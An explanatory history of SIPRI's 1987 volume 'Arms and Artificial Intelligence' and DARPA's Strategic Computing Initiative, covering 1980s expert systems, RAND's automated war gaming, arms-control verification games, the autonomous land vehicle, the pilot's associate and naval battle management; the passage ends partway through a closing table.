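# "Arms and Artificial Intelligence" (1987): Allan M. Din's SIPRI volume and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

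## The book, its authors and the AI of its time

*Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) covers the military uses of advanced computing and its potential uses in arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and disarmament, produced the book, and Oxford University Press published it. Its editor, Allan M. Din, was a senior research fellow at the institute. SIPRI called the volume the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. It argued that computers in military decision-making were less visible than many new weapons but had grown steadily more important since the start of the 1980s.

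The book has twelve chapters in four parts. The first part is Din's overview. In the second, Robert Dale introduces artificial intelligence, Lennart Fahlén covers the hardware it needs, and Alex Andrew compares human and machine intelligence in conflict. The third part is about weapons and strategy. In it, S. Ingvar Åkersten writes about the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme run from 1983 to 1993 by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that aimed to build machine intelligence for military use. Randolph Nikutta covers the automated battlefield, Herbert Lin covers the software of missile defence, and three Soviet authors, Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev, write about disarmament. The fourth part is about using computers for arms control. Din had thirteen fellow contributors, and the experts came from six countries.

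Din warned that military AI could lead to failures of control and to accidental war, which starts through error, false alarm or loss of control rather than a deliberate decision. He also thought that AI could strengthen arms control. This account of the book is based on SIPRI's description, the table of contents and later scholars' summaries, not on the chapters themselves. For two of the arms control chapters, it uses papers by the same authors on the same subjects. The volume drew some academic notice, including a three-page *Book Review* (1989).

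### How an expert system works

Practical AI in the mid-1980s mostly meant expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case. Paul K. Davis, one of Din's contributors, had a background in chemistry, physics and defence planning. He directed a large expert-system project at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that works for the US military. Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, described the standard method somewhat irreverently. A "knowledge engineer" finds a cooperative specialist, "bleeds the expert dry of rules", turns those rules into a program, tests it on the same person and then fixes whatever went wrong.

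The finished program holds a list of facts and a list of rules. A part called the interpreter compares each rule's conditions with the facts. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the interpreter adds the rule's conclusion to the list of facts, and that new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule. The interpreter repeats this process until no rule adds anything new, and the list of facts is then the answer.

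Take an invented system that classifies aircraft approaching an air base. It has four rules:

1. If the aircraft answers a radio query with a valid military code, then it is friendly.
2. If it answers with a civil code and flies inside an airline corridor, then it is civilian.
3. If it gives no answer and flies towards the base, then it is suspect.
4. If it is suspect and flies faster than 700 km/h, then it is hostile.

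An aircraft heads for the base at 1,100 km/h and gives no answer. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply, but rule 3 does, so the interpreter adds "suspect" to the facts. That fact and the speed together satisfy rule 4, and the system reports a hostile aircraft. It can display rules 3 and 4 as its reasons, so an officer who disagrees can see which rule to dispute.

If an airliner leaves its corridor to avoid a storm while still sending its civil code, no rule fits and the system returns nothing. Rule 2 fails because the airliner has left the corridor, and rule 3 fails because it has answered. If the same airliner then loses electrical power and heads for the base's runway at 800 km/h, rules 3 and 4 both apply, and the system labels it hostile, giving reasons but no sign of doubt. Whoever wrote the rules had not thought of a civil aircraft with a dead radio, and a programmer can add a fifth rule only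 after thinking of that case. In *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, Lueck (2019) identifies this as the general limit of such programs, which can interpret only matters for which somebody has specified a rule.

By contrast, systems that learn from data extract their own patterns from many examples that a programmer supplies, then apply those patterns to new cases. They can handle situations that nobody wrote down, but even their developers often cannot trace how they reach a result.

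Builders of expert systems knew that their rules were brittle, and some tried to work around the problem. In *An Expert System for Indications and Warning Analysis*, Lenat and colleagues (1983) gave every rule a strong and a weak version of its conditions and ran the two sets separately. When the two runs differed on an important conclusion, the analyst knew which few facts to double-check. In the aircraft example, a strict speed limit of 900 km/h and a loose one of 600 would show that the verdict on the airliner depends on its speed. This method helps when a measurement is unreliable, but not when a rule is missing, like the one for a dead radio.

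### Four chapters on arms control

The fourth part of the book is about what such tools could do for verification, which means checking that the parties to an arms control agreement comply with it. Verification cannot rule out every breach. Schörnig (2022), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, gives it two more modest aims, which are to make cheating more burdensome and to reveal a violation early enough for the other side to react.

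Torleiv Orhaug's chapter covers computer applications in monitoring and verification. The subject was as much political as technical. In an earlier book on verification, SIPRI had noted the suspicion that governments sometimes called an agreement unverifiable to hide that they didn't want it, though it granted that most proposals also raised genuine concerns. Better computers could help with the genuine concerns, but a government that opposed a treaty for other reasons would find another objection.

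Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour approached verification through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. *Inspection games in arms control* defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking. According to the paper, a new phase of the field began in 1985, dominated by treaties with far-reaching verification, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

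Suppose that an inspector and the state it inspects choose at the same time, and that inspections cost something. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector would have no reason to inspect, and without inspections the state would gain by cheating. Certain compliance therefore cannot last. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, analysed a game of this type and found three possible equilibria (combinations of choices that neither side can improve on alone), none of which includes certain compliance. The inspector can instead move first by announcing an inspection strategy and credibly committing to it. It can then deter violation with certainty, and this generally leaves neither side worse off and at least one better off, provided that the probability of detection is above a threshold.

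Some invented numbers show where a threshold like this comes from. Let an undetected violation be worth 1 to the cheating state, let a detected one cost it 3, and let compliance be worth 0. The inspector inspects with probability *q*, and an inspection catches a violation with probability *d*. On average, cheating then brings

(1 − *qd*) × 1 − *qd* × 3 = 1 − 4*qd*,

which is negative once *qd* exceeds 1/4. If inspections catch half of all violations, the inspector need only promise to inspect more than half the time. If they catch one in five, even constant inspection fails, because *qd* never rises above 0.2. Better monitoring technology, Orhaug's subject, raises *d* and can carry a treaty over the line. The commitment has to come from the inspector's government, and no sensor supplies that.

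In the book's last chapter, Din presented his own program, ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control. Treaties suit such a system in principle, because they consist largely of definitions and numerical limits, which translate readily into if-then rules. Judging whether an ambiguous activity counts as a breach is harder. In *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), John Mallery, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed the AI systems then published on international relations and foreign policy. He saw promise in them as research but found none ready for use in practical decisions, and he considered it ill-advised to apply AI to critical areas of national defence.

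### RAND's automated war game

Davis's chapter covered knowledge-based simulation for studying nuclear strategy. By then his group, the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, had spent years on the most ambitious system that any of the arms control authors could cite, and the group described its difficulties frankly in its reports.

The project grew out of a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the existing ways of analysing nuclear strategy were deficient. Shukiar (1985) explained in *Automated War Gaming* that both methods available to analysts had weaknesses. They could run a war game in which human teams played the two superpowers. These games captured politics and surprises, but nobody could repeat one with a single decision changed, because the players already knew how it had gone. Analysts could instead run a mathematical simulation, which could be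 repeated exactly or with any number changed. But simulations left out how leaders behave, and studies based on them tended to end in counting weapons.

RAND's answer was to keep the game but replace the Soviet team with a "Red Agent" and the American team with a "Blue Agent". A "Scenario Agent" made decisions for third countries such as Britain and France, and a "Force Agent", a conventional simulation model, moved the forces and calculated the results of combat. Since nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would act in a nuclear crisis, the group planned several versions of the Red and Blue Agents, which it called "Ivans" and "Sams". The Sams might differ, for example, in whether they would avoid nuclear war at all costs.

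The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated to officials in January 1981, described any situation by fifteen numbers, for such things as the location and level of the conflict, and treated it as a point in fifteen-dimensional space. The designers had prescribed an action for a fairly small number of points. When a new situation arose, the program found the nearest of these points and took the action stored there, so it was not really a rule-based system. This method produced quick and plausible decisions, and it persuaded the officials to continue. But the distances depended on subjective choices about how to scale quite different things against each other, and Davis called the result "essentially a black box".

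Later versions used explicit rules in a programming language close to English. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) gives a simple example in which, if NATO is mobilising, this particular Ivan treats that as warning of a general conventional war in Europe. The group arranged the rules in levels that copied a real chain of command. At the top, a national command module assessed the world situation, decided how far to escalate, set objectives and chose a war plan. Lower modules carried out the plan region by region.

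Shukiar's sample of rule code shows how a lower level worked. The plan for a Soviet theater of operations issues orders to deploy forces, then goes inactive while the Force Agent advances the clock. Three events can reactivate it. If the deployment is complete, the plan moves on. If the time limit has passed, it requests more time from the level above. If an event contradicts the plan's premises, such as a nuclear strike during a conventional campaign, it reports this to the higher level, which can loosen the limits or substitute another plan.

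Before adopting a new plan, the national command module was to test it by "look-ahead". For both the old plan and the new one, the system copied the entire state of the game, ran the game forward several days and then restored the copy. The opponent in these trial runs was Red's assumption about Blue rather than the real Blue Agent, and that assumption could be wrong, as a real government's can be. This was perhaps the most interesting idea in the design, but it was unfinished. In May 1985 Shukiar listed learning and the perception of the adversary as the most notable features still missing.

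Davis wrote in 1984 that the automated game ran but had far too few war plans and top-level decision rules. A year later, Shukiar still saw a technical risk that the group would be unable to write the plans in a form that military specialists could review and change without much help from programmers. Davis also reported that the project's computer scientists, retired officers, historians, economists and other members sometimes took months to notice that they had misunderstood each other.

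Gaps in the rules, like the one affecting the airliner, worried the group because they matter more when the subject is nuclear escalation. Davis accepted that there would always be gaps. His remedy was to lay out the possible situations in tables, so that a reader could see which ones the rules covered, and to have the program alert the user whenever it had only very general guidance. This improves on a system that gives a confident answer regardless, but it still depends on someone having listed the situations.

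The most basic limit on military expert systems was that they needed experts, and nobody had fought a nuclear war, or even a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Davis and colleagues conceded in 1986 that no one could supply a reliable set of tested rules, and they called their own favourable conclusions about the prototypes "inherently and unabashedly subjective".

Davis (1989) argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that nobody can validate such models against evidence, so their value lies mainly in making assumptions and chains of reasoning explicit. The study asked what might lead a government to strike first with nuclear weapons. Davis began by writing short stories that ended plausibly in a first strike, compared them with research on human error, and sorted the results into a tree of possible reasons. Most paths in the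 tree involved desperation and fatalism, such as the belief that total war was inevitable and imminent, and few involved cold calculation. He concluded that analysts usually gave the vulnerability of weapons too much weight compared with leaders' state of mind. This sensible finding came from people thinking hard and using the model to keep the argument in order, and Davis himself called the study essentially a think piece.

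Davis (1989) remained enthusiastic, crediting the models in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* with "enormous, even revolutionary, potential". RAND's own experience gives good support to the claim that the models forced analysts to spell out what they believed about the other side. These reports don't show that the models could predict what a Soviet leader would do.

### From rules to data

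Looking back at Din's volume, Schörnig judged that its AI was limited because processing power was scarce and memory expensive. Speed mattered at RAND, where the group wrote a new programming language that ran perhaps 500 to 1,000 times faster than the old one. But hardware explains only part of the limitation, because Davis also had no experts on nuclear war, and a more powerful computer would not have changed that.

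Verification has changed a lot since then because it has the data. Schörnig describes projects that trained software to recognise running nuclear facilities in photographs from Flickr, to tell uranium mills from harmless copper mills, and to find smuggled small arms in X-rays of shipping containers. Learning systems may also help to separate weak earthquakes from nuclear tests. In 2022 the image projects were still proofs of concept. Schörnig wanted AI only to support human inspectors, since results depend heavily on the choice of training data and the reasoning is hard to inspect. An inspector who accuses a state of cheating has to explain why, which was easier with the old rule-based programs.

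War gaming has gained less from machine learning because there are no records of nuclear wars to learn from, a problem that also troubled RAND in the 1980s. Davis has nevertheless returned to the subject. In *Artificial intelligence for wargaming and modeling*, which first appeared online in 2022, Davis and Bracken (2025) propose that AI should help players understand how an adversary sees a conflict, including the adversary's uncertainties and mistaken impressions. The Ivans and Sams had a similar purpose.

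Some current work treats AI as the subject of inspection rather than a tool for it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers how states could verify an agreement on AI. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of how the parties use their computer chips, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to sites when the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

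## DARPA's 1983 plan and the autonomous land vehicle

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) is the founding document of the Strategic Computing Initiative, the subject of Åkersten's chapter. It makes its military case with an example of a computer that failed in a situation nobody had planned for. In a recent war, one side relied on a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. Its opponents, who had the same radar, flew in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the centre of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the troops had no way to enter it into the machine. Programmers had to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars, which took several days even as an emergency job.

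DARPA wanted computers that could cope with such surprises, and it put much of its hope in expert systems because users could quickly change the systems' rules.

### Push and pull

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, traces the idea to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all about to improve sharply, and that combining them could produce intelligent machines. The plan seemed urgent because Japan's government had announced a "fifth generation" computer programme aimed at AI, which many in Congress found more alarming than the Soviet Union. President Reagan was also eager to spend more on military research.

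Kahn wanted to build a broad base of technology and go wherever the research led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme to Congress, the White House and the armed services, and insisted on products they would want. The plan contained both views, and according to Roland and Shiman, nobody ever reconciled them.

DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Only $48 million, or 16 per cent, of the $295 million for the first three years was for military applications. DARPA expected that share to grow later, though Cooper's products were already a large part of the sales pitch.

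The plan arranged the work in layers. The bottom layer consisted of shared facilities such as computer networks and chip-making services. The next layer was chips, made of silicon or of gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better. The layer above that was new types of computer, especially parallel machines, which split a problem among many processors working at once. These machines were to run software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. The top layer consisted of three applications, one for each service: the autonomous land vehicle for the Army, the pilot's associate for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy.

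DARPA meant the applications to "pull" the technologies beneath them. The vehicle's designers would state what it had to recognise and by when. Vision researchers would work out how much computing this took, and the computer designers would pass their own requirements on to the chip makers. Each layer had target dates. Vision software was to recognise crude objects in simple terrain by 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, deal with obstacles in complex terrain by 1990 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. Signal processors were to reach a billion operations a second by 1986 and a trillion by the end of the decade.

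DARPA chose a land vehicle partly by accident. Kahn had first proposed an underwater craft, which would have faced no terrain or obstacles, but the Navy already had secret research of that kind. Clint Kelly, who organised the applications, then asked vision researchers what they could achieve and when, and "added twenty percent" to their answers. After they objected, Kelly settled for targets he considered too easy, though the researchers still considered them too hard.

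### The computing gap

The plan's example of a finished product was a reconnaissance vehicle that could cross 50 km of country on its own, at speeds of up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated the requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments. The ratios in the last column follow from its figures.

| | Needed | Available in 1983 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the navigation expert system | 6,500 | 2,000 on average | about 3 |
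| Rules applied per second | 7,000 | 50–100 | 70–140 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 10–100 billion | 30–40 million | 250–3,300 |

The 1983 figure for vision applies to the most powerful conventional computers of the day. The vehicle's computers also had to fit within 15 cubic feet (0.4 cubic metres), weigh no more than 500 pounds (230 kg) and use less than a kilowatt. DARPA estimated that this required cutting the size, weight and power consumption of existing equipment by a factor of 10 to 10,000.

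Single-processor computers would not improve fast enough to close this gap in time. DARPA expected them to get at most 20 to 30 per cent faster each year. Even at 30 per cent, a 250-fold improvement takes 21 years and a 3,300-fold one takes 31. The plan therefore depended heavily on parallel machines.

In one experiment described in the plan, a university robot made its way down a corridor with obstacles in it, analysing the scene again after every metre. Each analysis took 15 minutes of computing. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same analysis would have to run 15,000 times faster. Outdoors, it would also have to deal with mud, trees and changing weather.

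### From camera to steering

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, about 3 metres high and weighing 8 tons. *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (1985), by the Army specialists Leighty and Lane, described how its parts worked together.

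A colour video camera delivered 30 pictures a second, and an image processor turned each one into a grid of 512 by 484 points. A laser scanner swept a beam over the ground ahead. The beam's brightness rose and fell in a regular wave, and the farther away a surface was, the more the returning wave lagged behind the outgoing one. The scanner measured this lag at 64 by 256 points to produce a coarse map of distances every one or two seconds.

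The vision program then traced the edges of the road in the picture and calculated where they lay on the ground. A single picture does not give distances, so one early version assumed that the ground was flat. Suppose the camera is 3 metres up and sees a point on the road along a line that drops 1 metre for every 10 metres forward. On flat ground, that point must be 30 metres away. But if the road rises by a metre, the line meets it after only 20 metres. The program still places the point 30 metres away, so it overestimates both the distance to the point and the width of the road there by half.

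The edge points formed the "scene model", which at this stage was little more than a list of where the two sides of the road were. A reasoning program compared each new model with earlier ones to check whether it was plausible, then computed a smooth path from it. A pilot program compared this path with the vehicle's actual position, heading and speed, and corrected any errors. The vehicle steered like a tank, by slowing or reversing the wheels on one side.

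Leighty and Lane reported that the system needed 1.75 seconds to find the road in one picture. At 10 km/h the vehicle travelled almost 5 metres in that time, and the camera took about 50 more pictures that the system never used. The computers were already close to their limit and could not analyse the video and the laser data together.

Later versions were to choose their own route from a digital map after an operator named a destination. If something blocked the way, the vehicle would look for a path around it, then for a new route, and would ask the operator for help only if both failed.

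### The demonstrations

DARPA added an easy first demonstration to the schedule for May 1985. On a fairly straight paved road near Denver, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, according to Roland and Shiman. That is about 3.5 km/h, although Leighty and Lane gave the speed as 5 km/h. The rules allowed the vehicle to drive up to a quarter of the way without using its vision, and it used its vision for 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the distance.

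The official goal for 1985 was 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h, with no obstacles. In November the vehicle passed a test that included straight stretches at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a stop at a junction and a turn to head back. This time it was not allowed to drive blind. Leighty and Lane credited it with the full 2 km at 10 km/h.

The goal for 1986 was to drive 5 km at up to 20 km/h while avoiding fixed obstacles. The demonstration that June went well, but Martin Marietta didn't start adding the obstacle-avoidance software until that summer. The vehicle reached 20 km/h in November 1987, a year late, and averaged 14 km/h. It also steered around plastic rubbish bins on the road at up to 8 km/h.

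The goal for 1987 was to cross 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route the vehicle had planned itself. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, tested software that drove the vehicle around gullies, bushes and rocks using only a digital map and its sensors. According to Roland and Shiman, no autonomous vehicle had done this before. The researchers had thought the program's targets too hard, but the vehicle was only about a year late in road driving and much closer to schedule off-road.

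Despite these successes, the vision system was fragile. Its performance changed with the light and the position of the sun, and could differ from one test to the next. It could tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, so dirt that heavy vehicles had carried onto the road confused it. Tree shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and the glitter of the low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the road also caused trouble. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who tested smaller robots in a Pittsburgh park, found that their software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because the trunks had sharp edges. They had to mark the real road with masking tape.

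Maryland tried four road-finding programs. Under some conditions, the first calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground, and the third handled hills but not curves. The fourth handled curves but was too slow for the onboard computers, and it was the only one of the four that failed for lack of computing power.

### Why DARPA ended the vehicle project

Cooper had expected the vehicle to pull new technology out of the laboratories. The laboratories needed a head start for that to work, but Martin Marietta got its contract first, in August 1984, and the vision researchers received theirs between January 1985 and some time in 1986. Because a demonstration was always a few months away, the company bought most of its components off the shelf and avoided anything experimental that might fail in public. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the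 laboratories' research.

On 6 November 1987, the day after the rubbish-bin demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones, which would have led to a 50 km drive at up to 50 km/h in 1990, and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them came. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone was going to cost another $3 million to $4 million a year.

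The autonomous land vehicle also had no customer. In 1985 Leighty and Lane wrote that Army users wanted such vehicles but that the laboratories warned the technology was immature. By 1988 the Army still had no formal requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was too easy to hit because it was huge, slow and painted white. The officer had misunderstood the purpose of a research vehicle, but DARPA had failed to win the Army's support for that purpose. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

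### From machine intelligence to fast computers

By then the whole programme was turning away from AI. Kahn and Cooper had left in 1985, and deep budget cuts followed in 1986. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked both the computing power and the basic ideas it needed. He compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, and he put what money he could into parallel computers.

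Stephen Squires, who ran the work on those computers, was aiming for a trillion calculations a second. In the 1983 plan, speed had been a means of making machines see and reason, but now it became the goal, and DARPA increasingly justified it by the needs of science. A government-wide programme for high-performance computing took over the effort in the early 1990s. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion.

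DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its funding before they finished, so they had some reason to be harsh, but their verdict is mixed. They argue that the programme failed at its main aim because its parts never connected into a working system. Managers can plan a project like the Apollo spacecraft backwards from a launch date because the components exist or are within reach. In 1983 nobody had invented a reliable way for a computer to recognise a road, and nobody could predict when somebody would. Roland and Shiman even suspect that the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance". But they also think it probably spent its money as well as any government research programme, and better than most.

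The strongest argument for the programme is its hardware. It supported the Connection Machine, a parallel computer whose second version had about 64,000 simple processors and by 1988 could sustain 2 billion to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. That was near the lower end of what DARPA had said vision would need, although the measures are not quite the same. The programme also helped university researchers get their own chip designs made, and DARPA estimated in 1988 that it had contributed to 100 doctorates in computer science. But the new machines were very hard to program. Congress's auditors complained in 1993 that DARPA had neglected software and favoured two manufacturers. One of them, the maker of the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy a year later.

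Speech recognition improved as computers got faster, and it met or exceeded the plan's goals. Vision did not, because nobody had a method for interpreting pictures reliably, even when machines were fast enough to process them. The shortage of computing power, which DARPA had carefully calculated in 1983, proved easier to solve than the problem of interpretation.

Some of the initiative's spending on computer vision led indirectly to later driverless vehicles. In 1985, frustrated with Martin Marietta's test bed, Carnegie Mellon proposed its own van, the Navlab, which carried its computers and the graduate students who ran them. In early tests it moved at 10 centimetres a second. After DARPA cancelled the autonomous land vehicle, the university continued its work. Its second Navlab, based on an Army truck and paid for by a later DARPA programme, reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on the highway.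 It used neural networks, which learn from examples and which the Strategic Computing Initiative had largely dismissed, so the initiative deserves less credit for the second vehicle's speed than for supporting the researchers and their first van.

In 2025, Ukrainian forces used ground robots to carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, mostly with a human operator steering by remote control.

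## The pilot's associate and battle management

The autonomous land vehicle had to act on its own, but in the Strategic Computing Initiative's other two applications, expert systems advised people, who still made the decisions. The pilot's associate was meant to help a fighter pilot in flight, and battle management systems to help commanders and their staffs assess a situation, predict events and choose a plan.

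In its 1983 plan, DARPA argued that incoming data and dozens of switches, buttons and knobs overwhelmed pilots in combat. The associate would take over routine chores and do things pilots could hardly do at all, such as spotting the subtle early signs of a malfunction. Each pilot would train a personal copy. If the aircraft lost part of a wing, for example, the associate might reset the controls to the sensitivity its pilot preferred. DARPA estimated that monitoring the basic power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, and that computers would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than they could at the time.

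### Five expert systems in one cockpit

Early studies for DARPA divided the work of the pilot's associate among five expert systems, for aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics, mission planning and communication with the pilot. These systems were meant to cooperate if, for example, a fighter on its way to a target detected an unmapped missile radar.

1. Situation assessment identifies the type of radar from its signal, adds it to the picture of the battle and estimates whether its missiles can reach the aircraft.
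2. Aircraft status reports that a fuel valve has stuck, so some of the remaining fuel is unusable.
3. Tactics proposes an immediate turn and countermeasures.
4. Mission planning looks for a new route to the target that avoids the radar and that the usable fuel allows.
5. The pilot interface shows the warning and the turn first, and holds back the new route until the pilot has time for it.

The interface also had to infer the pilot's intentions. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reproduces a diagram of the interface's design. The program compared the pilot's actions with its stored plans. If the pilot turned away from the radar, it could infer that the pilot had accepted the evasive manoeuvre. Actions that fitted no plan went to an error monitor, since they might be mistakes.

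A separate Air Force program shows how a computer could do the fourth step. Major Robert Kruchten described it in *Advanced Computer Aids in the Planning and Execution of Air Warfare*, the proceedings of a 1986 conference held by AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. The program draws a straight line towards the target until the line enters the range of an enemy weapon. There it splits the route in two, one passing clockwise around the edge of the danger zone and the other anticlockwise. It splits again at each new zone, always extends whichever route is least dangerous so far, and drops any route that needs too much fuel. It selects the first route to reach the target.

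Kruchten's program took less than half a minute to plan a route in very complex surroundings, because it considered only routes along the edges of danger zones or straight towards the target. It gave up some precision for this speed, treating a weapon as equally dangerous everywhere within its range, and an error in the weapon's assumed position could spoil the route.

### The demonstrations

In February 1986 two teams won contracts for the pilot's associate. Lockheed led a team of eight companies and universities that received $13.2 million from DARPA to work on air combat. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies that received $8.8 million to work on attacking ground targets. According to Roland and Shiman, both firms paid half the costs because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter. The Air Force ran most of the project from its laboratory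 in Dayton, Ohio. It gave the contractors few firm specifications, and one of its scientists recalled the statement of work as an "almost philosophical document".

Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The Good Science Project reports that the system detected and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow. At that rate, advice that should take five seconds would take thirty, during which an aircraft flying at 900 km/h would cover 7.5 km.

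Nobody considered this a failure, because the software was not running on the fastest machines available and the planners expected to move it to parallel computers around 1990. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data and used faster computers and programming languages. The Air Force was pleased with the first demonstration and wanted a version that could help fly missions within three years.

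Lockheed's engineers had meanwhile run into a problem that faster computers could not solve. The five expert systems could exchange messages, but when the engineers first ran them together, each system pursued its own strategy and the pilot received conflicting advice. In the radar example, the tactics system might recommend a sharp turn while the mission-planning system recommended a steady course to save fuel.

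Their answer was a "plan and goal graph", a shared record of the current goals and the plans that could achieve them. The program used it to match the pilot's actions to a goal, so that all five systems could plan for the same one. Brachman and colleagues count this among the project's real accomplishments.

The associate also had no general method for geometric reasoning, such as recognising an enemy's manoeuvre and working out where it would put the two aircraft, which a human pilot does constantly in a dogfight. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager for the project, wrote in 1991 that the system had also needed better ways to reason under uncertainty, to model the pilot and to check that a large expert system was correct. By about then it was clear that the associate would not reach the cockpit, though the project left the Air Force with some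 useful engineering lessons and a list of research problems.

### The Navy's systems

DARPA's original battle management plan was at least as ambitious. A system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts would display the battle area, suggest what the enemy intended, generate plans, simulate their results and write the order for the plan the commander chose. It would revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

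The Navy divided the work between ship and shore. On shore, at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, it planned five expert systems:

- The force requirements system would monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them to tasks.
- The capabilities assessment system would compare American and hostile forces.
- The other three would simulate campaigns, write operations plans and help develop strategy for the whole region.

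The force requirements system came first. It took in the reports that the headquarters already received, including those on the condition of each ship. It applied rules relating a ship's condition and capabilities to the jobs it might do, and advised on which ships to send. If a destroyer on escort duty lost its sonar, for instance, a staff officer would want to know which other ships could hunt submarines, how soon they could arrive and what they would have to stop doing. The officer could type questions in English through a language program that recognised about 5,000 words, including ship names and naval jargon.

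The developers worked in a room near the operational headquarters, using the same data as the staff on an isolated system that could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first prototype arrived in June 1986. Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 the system did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours, and that the Navy routinely used it to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships. This is the best evidence that any of the initiative's original applications became useful to its customer.

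But it was the least ambitious of the five systems. Work on capabilities assessment began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three did not start until 1988.

The shipboard system, designed to assess threats to the carrier group and recommend responses, went to sea on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. Exercises that May convinced the Navy that it was useful. An improved version went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific but still could not keep up with events in real time.

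Much of the knowledge in the system was secret, and its developers at Carnegie Mellon neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They built each version with made-up data and sent it to a Navy laboratory, which added the real data. The Navy removed everything secret before returning the system for more work, so the researchers never saw how it was being used.

### Planning for the Army and Air Force

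DARPA later added a system for the Army, AirLand Battle Management, named after the doctrine under which ground and air forces would fight together in Europe. Its three main expert systems were to plan the movements of a corps, the movements of a division within it, and the corps's artillery fire. They had to exchange plans, because a division can't move through an area that the corps artillery is about to shell.

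DARPA aimed to cut the time for preparing a corps battle plan from three days to two hours. The Army tested prototypes as they became ready, in trials rather than regular service. One experimental system, which the research company MITRE built for an infantry division in Washington state, received enthusiastic reviews.

The AirLand programme also helped to pay for TEMPLAR, an Air Force aid for planning the daily order that assigns every squadron its targets, aircraft, weapons and attack times. According to a paper in the AGARD proceedings by Peter Priest, an Air Force lieutenant, preparing the order took more than 50 people about 12 hours, and the intelligence they used could be 36 hours old.

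TEMPLAR built on KRS, a research program that planned attacks on enemy airfields. Two other lieutenants, Kevin Benner and Michael Hilton, explained how KRS worked. It represented each mission as a form with 13 blanks, such as target, aircraft, base, weapons and departure time. A planner could type a sentence asking for three F-111 bombers to hit a certain runway, and the program filled in the target and the type and number of aircraft. If the planner then chose the German air base at Hahn, the program highlighted a conflict, because Hahn had no F-111s.

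The planner could also let the program fill in the remaining blanks. For each one, it listed the possible values and chose one. When a choice broke a rule, the program used that rule to identify which earlier entries might be at fault, and could change those without starting again. It never changed what the planner had entered. It stopped at the first plan that broke no rules and did not look for the best one, partly because "best" might mean the fewest flights on one day and the safest mission on another.

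If an enemy attack closed a base with four missions due to depart, KRS could move them to other bases in three minutes. But it ignored airspace control and the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft, and Benner and Hilton stressed that it was not ready for use in the field.

The reported time savings are of very different kinds:

| System | Without it | With it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
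| Pacific Fleet force requirements | 15 hours | 90 minutes | Reported from use |
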